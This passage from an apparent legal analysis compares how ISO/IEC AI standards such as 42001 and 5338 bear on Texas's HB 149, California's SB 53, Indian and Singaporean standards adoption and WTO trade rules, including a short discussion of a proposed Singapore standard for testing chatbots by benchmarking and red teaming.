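The Texas AI law, HB 149, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It gives a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for AI systems" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, so a company relying on that standard would have to persuade a Texas court that it qualifies. The company could point out that Colorado's 2024 act listed 42001 alongside the NIST framework. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, could also qualify, but it is hard to prove substantial compliance with a document that contains only advice.

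Lawyers also disagree about when the defence applies. DLA Piper presents compliance with a framework as a safe harbour by itself. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, compliance protects a company only if the company discovers the violation itself, for example through feedback or testing.

The wording suggests that frameworks play an even narrower role. In DLA Piper's quotation, the words "an internal review process" come directly after the reference to frameworks. The most natural reading is that a company must follow a framework only if it found the violation through an internal review. On that reading, a company that found the violation through adversarial testing would not need to follow a framework. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 but leaves the attorney general to discover its violations would probably not be protected.

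The Texas Legislature took a clearer approach in a cybersecurity statute, which lists the ISO/IEC 27000 series among the frameworks it accepts. A business relying on those standards would still have to show that its security programme conforms to them, but would not have to argue that they qualify.

### California's duty to explain

California's SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing the risks of its most advanced models.

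The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Office of the Governor of California (2025) summarises this as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" them. That summary is stronger than the law, because a developer that has considered ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it can truthfully describe its approach without having incorporated anything.

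The developer must also comply with its own framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Suppose one developer writes in its framework that it will carry out an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 before releasing each frontier model. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, but if the developer releases a model without the assessment, it breaches its framework and therefore SB 53. A second developer writes that it "considers international standards where appropriate", which it could hardly breach. The law thus exposes the more specific company to more legal risk. Publication still gives developers some reason to be specific, because customers and journalists can compare the two statements.

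ISO/IEC 42001 can also supply only part of such a framework, because SB 53 requires the developer to describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and 42001 contains no such thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also cover large frontier developers, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can serve as an Illinois audit only if the act, or a rule under it, accepts the standard as a criterion. Likewise, the standard's role in New York depends only on the wording of the RAISE Act.

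### India's adoption of ISO/IEC 5338

The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text of ISO/IEC 5338 "without deviations" in July 2024. The foreword to the Indian edition replaces "International Standard" with "Indian Standard" and lists the Indian equivalents of the documents that 5338 cites. Adoption does not oblige companies to follow the standard, because Indian Standards are voluntary unless a contract, a law or a government order makes them compulsory. The Bureau of Indian Standards Act of 2016 allows the central government to issue such orders, and the government has done so for goods such as toys.

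The main practical benefit is that buyers can refer to a domestic document. Suppose an Indian bank invites bids for a credit-scoring system and requires conformity to IS/ISO/IEC 5338. The winning supplier must carry out the standard's processes or justify leaving out any that are irrelevant. If the supplier never checks for data drift, the bank can claim a breach of contract. Because 5338 sets no minimum accuracy, the bank should set its own in the contract.

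If SC 42 amends ISO/IEC 5338, the Indian text stays the same until the Bureau of Indian Standards adopts the amendment. A supplier that sells in several countries should therefore check which edition each contract cites.

### Singapore and the testing of generative AI

Singapore has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024, according to SUTD's *Launch of Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). The Singapore Accreditation Council, the national accreditation body, opened a programme for 42001 in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). Accreditation gives buyers more reason to trust a certificate but does not protect the certificate holder from legal claims.

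Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 concerns tests of the AI system itself. The document will contain requirements and guidance for assessing the quality, including safety, of systems that receive and produce text, such as chatbots. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) names two main methods. In benchmarking, testers score a system against criteria they set in advance. In red teaming, they try to provoke failures with prompts they adapt as they go. The proposal does not cover attacks such as data poisoning.

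One aim is to make results reproducible and comparable. However, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the document will set objectives without technical figures such as a minimum number of prompts. This could undermine the aim. If a system gives a dangerous answer to a share p of prompts, and a tester tries n independent prompts, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer is:

(1 − p)^n

The health chatbot in the earlier example gave dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations. A tester who tries 100 prompts has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, while a tester who tries 1,000 has a 0.7% chance. The two could pursue the same objectives and report opposite results. To prevent this, the document could require testers to report the number of prompts they used and the failure rate their test could reliably detect.

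National bodies had finished voting on whether to start work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 by 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. A year later, ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, with a working group draft. Singapore's government went ahead without it in May 2026, announcing a voluntary scheme to accredit companies that test AI systems, as The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports. Assessors will judge the testers' competence against guidelines such as Singapore's Starter Kit, which covers five risks of language models. If 42119-8 ends up similar to that kit, testers in Singapore will have little to change, while competitors elsewhere may have to learn a new method.

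### The trade rule that favours international standards

International law also gives governments a reason to use ISO/IEC standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits the use of product rules to keep out foreign goods. It covers technical regulations, which are compulsory rules on a product's characteristics or related production methods. Under Article 2.4, governments must use relevant international standards "as a basis" for these regulations if the standards exist or will soon be complete. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation pursues an aim such as safety and follows the international standard, other countries must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can prove otherwise.

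Article 2.4 has an exception for standards that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" means of achieving a legitimate objective. In the leading case, EU rules reserved the name "sardines" on tinned fish for one species, found mainly in European waters, while an international food standard let Peru sell another species under a name such as "Peruvian sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU in 2002, holding that a regulation that contradicts a standard does not use it as a basis. It also held that the complaining country must prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate, which Peru had done.

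A country that wanted the EU to base Article 17 of the AI Act on ISO/IEC 42001 would have a harder case. The EU could cite the Commission's reasons for rejecting 42001 to argue that the standard cannot ensure the protection the Act requires. The agreement's code for standards bodies, which covers voluntary texts such as EN 18286, similarly favours international standards and gives "an insufficient level of protection" as a possible reason to depart from them.

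The rule has other limits. The agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to a credit-scoring service that a company runs online. It does not cover the specifications governments write for their own purchases. Only governments can bring a WTO case, so a company that objects to a national AI rule has to persuade its government to bring one.

### What the same standard is worth in each place

The table compares the legal position of a developer that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001.

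| Place | Role of the standard in law | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission cites EN 18286 instead | No presumption of conformity, but procedures it can reuse |
| Colorado, from 2027 | The act names no AI standard | No defence, but possible evidence of care |
| Texas | The law accepts "recognized" frameworks | Possibly a defence, probably only for violations it discovers itself |
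| California | Large frontier developers describe their approach to standards | Material for its framework, with which it must then comply |
| India | Voluntary unless a contract, law or order requires it | The ability to meet a buyer's terms |
| Singapore | Voluntary, with accredited certification | A more credible certificate, but no legal protection |

Only Texas may treat conformity as part of a defence, and a developer there would need both a certificate and proof of how it found the violation. Colorado's new act requires developers to keep, for at least three years, records that demonstrate compliance, including version numbers and change logs. The certificate alone satisfies none of these laws, so a company that sells in several of these places should design its 42001 records to meet each law's requirements.
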